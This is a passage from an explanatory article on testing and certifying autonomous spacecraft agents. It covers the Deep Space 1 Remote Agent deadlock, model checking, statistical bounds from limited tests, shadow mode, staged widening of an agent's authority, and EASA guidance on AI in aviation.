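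At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that the agent had not switched the engine off. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, but the rest of the agent was still running. The spacecraft was in no apparent danger. An ion engine pushes very gently, so a late shutdown does far less harm than with a conventional engine. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), controllers collected diagnostic data and halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m. By then the agent had met about 70% of its objectives.

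The team found the error that afternoon and wrote a correction. They also designed a six-hour run to meet the remaining objectives, and tested it overnight in about ten hours. The managers approved the run but not the correction, which nobody had tested enough. They judged that the error was very unlikely to recur in six hours, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

The second run, on May 21, met the remaining objectives but had an unplanned fault. A message about the state of the ion engine disappeared between the flight software and the gateway, so the agent's record of the engine became wrong. This did no harm, and Bernard and colleagues report that nobody found the cause.

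NASA could therefore announce that the agent had met 100% of its objectives, even though something unexpected had gone wrong in both runs. An objective such as "replan following a simulated failure" required only one success, not a low failure rate.

### How two processes blocked each other

The executive froze because of a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes happen to run in a particular order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues published a simplified version of the code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

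Process A waits for a signal from process B, does some work and sends a signal back. B does the same in reverse. To avoid missing a signal that arrives while it is busy, A keeps a count of B's signals and waits only if the count has not changed. The failure happens like this:

1. A checks the count. It hasn't changed, so A is about to start waiting.
2. Before A does so, B sends its signal and the count goes up. Nobody is waiting yet, so the signal wakes nobody.
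3. B starts waiting for A's reply.
4. A starts waiting for the signal that B has already sent.

Neither process can continue, which is called a deadlock. A would have read the new count if B's signal had come slightly earlier, and the signal would have woken A if it had come slightly later. The usual fix is to put the check and the wait in a critical section, which is code that other processes can't interrupt.

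### What model checking found, and when

Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. They used a model checker, a program that explores every order in which processes can run. Two processes with ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and ordinary tests cover only those that occur during the test runs.

The 1997 check found five errors. Four came from processes running in unexpected orders, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The developers said that testing would probably not have found them. But the work was slow, because the researchers first had to spend 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model by hand. Running the checks then took about one week.

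After that check had ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight. The researchers aimed to evaluate the method and lacked the resources to check the whole agent. An easier precaution would have been to search all new code for a condition test followed by an unprotected wait.

After the deadlock, the researchers tried to find the error without being told where it was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code on a Friday, and another modelled the relevant part and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. This suggests that model checking could have found the error before the flight, though probably more slowly, because the researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised a pattern they had seen in 1997.

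Chien points out that model checking requires someone to write a formal description of what the program should do, and that this description may be wrong. Larger programs can also have too many possible states to explore. Testing can reveal errors but can't prove that none are left. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining errors per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's thoroughly checked software, and 1.4 in a broader survey. The onboard planner for the Perseverance rover has about 56,000 lines, so at those rates it would have roughly 6 or 78 remaining errors.

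### How little ten tests can show

If an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the failure rate at which the agent would have a 5% chance of passing every test. The last column below assumes the Hotbench's pace of ten tests in four weeks.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time on the Hotbench |
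|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 4 weeks |
| 59 | 5% | 24 weeks |
| 299 | 1% | 120 weeks |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 23 years |

If the agent failed one test, the team would need many more tests to show a failure rate of no more than 1%. It would need 473 in total, which would take more than three and a half years on the Hotbench.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the tests are independent and resemble the mission. Repeating one planned scenario ten times provides very little evidence of how the agent would handle a thruster failure.

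The deadlock shows how much this assumption matters. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes an engineer as saying that the team ran the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the error. By the formula, the error's rate should have been below about 0.1%, yet it appeared in the first flight. A difference between the flight and the ground runs explains this better than very bad luck does. Havelund and colleagues say that the order in which processes run is highly sensitive to the operating system and whatever else the computer is doing. Most of the ground runs must have been on the less realistic testbeds.

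### Where simulators help and mislead

Simulators are still the only practical way to run thousands of tests. They also let engineers choose the difficult cases instead of waiting for them. In the two-day run, the agent might have needed a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The engineers identified 25 moments when the form of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near and between them. These tests revealed two new errors and showed that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5% of starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

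As on Earth Observing-1, however, some tests were based on wrong assumptions about the spacecraft. The Remote Agent's planner tests assumed that the spacecraft would need at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took more than an hour. The automatic test generator also covered only pairs of settings, and one failure depended on a combination of three: how long the engine took to start, when the next pictures were due, and how long the first turn took.

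Suppose an agent passes 2,995 simulated tests, which suggests that its failure rate in the simulator is at most 0.1%. If the simulator is seriously wrong about 2% of real situations, and the agent fails in all of them, its real failure rate could be about 2.1%. Another 10,000 simulated runs would hardly change that figure. A few tests on real hardware could lower it much more by showing where the simulator is wrong.

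### Widening authority in stages

An operator can use the spacecraft itself to collect the missing evidence, provided that the agent's early mistakes do little harm. Suppose a company wants an agent to manage the heaters and eventually the battery of a satellite. It might widen the agent's authority like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Advance when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Makes decisions from a year of recorded telemetry | It breaks no limit, and engineers can explain every large difference from what the operators did | A new version makes decisions that nobody can explain |
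| Shadow mode | Makes decisions from live telemetry, which the satellite records but doesn't carry out | It runs for 60 days without crashing or answering late | It crashes or uses too much memory |
| Advice | Proposes heater settings for an operator to send | Reviewers find no harmful error in 299 varied proposals | It makes a harmful proposal, even if somebody catches it |
| Reversible actions | Changes heater settings within a narrow range, at first only during contacts | It makes 299 varied decisions without a harmful error, and the stop command works in a live test | A temperature leaves its safe range |
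| Wider authority | Manages the heaters and the battery between contacts | It has a record at one level before the next extension | It makes one serious error or too many minor ones |

The numbers are invented, but several missions have used parts of this approach. Perseverance's engineers tested its onboard planner on about a year of the rover's past operations, according to Chien. The Air Force CubeSat carried its safety monitors in shadow mode, and AstroForge plans to begin the same way with Solo. The Remote Agent could run at several levels of autonomy, from carrying out a sequence prepared on the ground to making its own plans from goals.

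The company should write down the conditions for widening the agent's authority before each stage begins. Otherwise, a team that is behind schedule may accept 40 days without a crash instead of the 60 it first intended.

Evidence from one stage only partly justifies giving an agent the authority of the next. An agent that has made 299 good heater decisions hasn't shown that it can manage the battery, so the company should treat the battery as a new function with its own trial.

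The rule for returning the agent to an earlier stage also needs a threshold. If the agent makes 100 decisions a month and the company accepts a minor error in 1% of them, it should expect about one a month, so returning the agent after a single minor error would be excessive. If the company does so after four or more in a month, it will do so unnecessarily about once every four and a half years. If the true error rate rises to 5%, this rule has a 74% chance of catching the change in the first month. For errors that could lose the satellite, one should be enough to return the agent to an earlier stage.

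The company can return to an earlier stage only if people can still do the work the agent took over. It therefore has to keep its ordinary command sequences up to date and its operators in practice, which reduces the savings from the agent.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode is a good test of whether an agent can read real telemetry, answer in time and keep running for months. It removes the danger of bad commands but not of excessive resource use. The Remote Agent could take up to 45% of Deep Space 1's processor, and a program that uses that much can disturb the flight software even if nobody carries out its decisions.

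The more important limitation is that the agent's decisions are never carried out, so it gets no data on their consequences. Suppose the heater agent would switch off a tank heater at 10:00, but the operators leave it on. At 11:00 the telemetry shows the tank at 15 °C, and the agent's next decision starts from there. If the agent had controlled the heater, the tank might have been at 6 °C. The shadow record can't show whether the agent would have switched the heater back on in time.

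This happens after every disagreement that changes the satellite's state. If the agent disagrees with the operators on 5% of its decisions, and the disagreements are independent, only 36% of 20-decision periods contain no disagreements. In the other 64%, some decisions may start from a state that the agent would not have reached. The problem is worst for an agent that works very differently from the operators, which may also be the most useful kind.

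Engineers can run a simulation from the point of each disagreement to estimate what the agent's choice would have led to. This is worth doing, but it reintroduces the simulator's errors. Engineers then need short live trials. The company might let the agent control one heater for ten minutes while the spacecraft is in contact with the ground, then for an hour, then for an orbit.

Disagreements are also hard to score, because the company sees the result of the operators' choice but not of the agent's. If it counts each disagreement as an error, it will reject an agent that makes better decisions than its staff.

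### When the software changes

A test result applies only to the version tested. On the Remote Agent project, a board reviewed every proposed change and became stricter as the flight approached. Bernard and colleagues report that it rejected 18 of 66 requests overall, but 6 of the last 10. Some of the rejected changes would have corrected known errors, but the board often preferred to keep the tested version and avoid the situations that triggered those errors.

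The managers made the same choice when they flew the second run with the deadlock still in the code. This was sensible for a six-hour run with a working stop command. It would have been unwise for a mission of several years, because the deadlock would have had many more chances to recur.

How many earlier test results still apply after an update depends on the type of agent. If engineers change one rule in a planner's model, they can often work out which plans use it and test those again, although the change can also interact unexpectedly with other rules. Retraining a neural network may change all its weights, so engineers can't assume that any of its behaviour is the same.

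Engineers can run the old and new versions of an agent on the same recorded data. If the two agree on 97% of cases, the engineers can concentrate on the other 3%. But they should still test the new version in shadow mode and then in a short trial of reversible actions, because even one different decision can lead to situations that are not in the recordings.

Test evidence can also lose its value when the software stays the same but its operating conditions change. When the Remote Agent's team compressed its scenario from six days to two, the planner had much less spare time between activities. It had to undo and revise its choices more often, and sometimes ran out of time. A satellite's agent can have the same problem when a battery ages or the operator adds a new instrument.

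### Certification in aviation

Aviation regulators are working on similar questions for learned systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), says the evidence should be in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. It asks for tests of normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and monitoring after the system enters service. It also warns that these systems can be sensitive to model updates, and that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

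EASA sorts AI into four levels. At Level 0 it processes information without any link to decisions, at Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it can act under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no intervention. The advice stage for the heater agent would correspond roughly to Level 1, and managing the battery between contacts to Level 3. However, EASA's levels describe the role of the system and the people who use it, not steps that a system completes by collecting flight hours.

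The guidance is least developed for the kinds of agent that spacecraft engineers most want to use. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that these cover Levels 1 and 2 and leave for later generative AI and systems trained by trial and reward, such as LeLaR. In June 2026, EASA released a further concept paper for comment that addresses training by reward and explores Level 3.

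Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint technical standard for machine learning in aircraft, which still appears to be a draft. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of December 31, 2026.

Regulators and satellite operators also differ in when they can collect evidence. The owner of an uncrewed satellite can let an agent make 299 real heater decisions and learn from its mistakes. An airline can't do this with passengers on board, so most of the evidence has to come before the system has any authority. However, Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA's proposal encourages controlled experimentation in lower-risk areas.

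In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expects the first applications to be systems that warn pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. These are sensible places to start because a warning system doesn't steer the aircraft. Engineers can run the runway system in shadow mode on ordinary flights, with its warnings hidden from the pilots, and compare each warning with where the aircraft stopped. They could answer most of their questions about the software this way, but they would need a simulator to find out how pilots respond to the warning.
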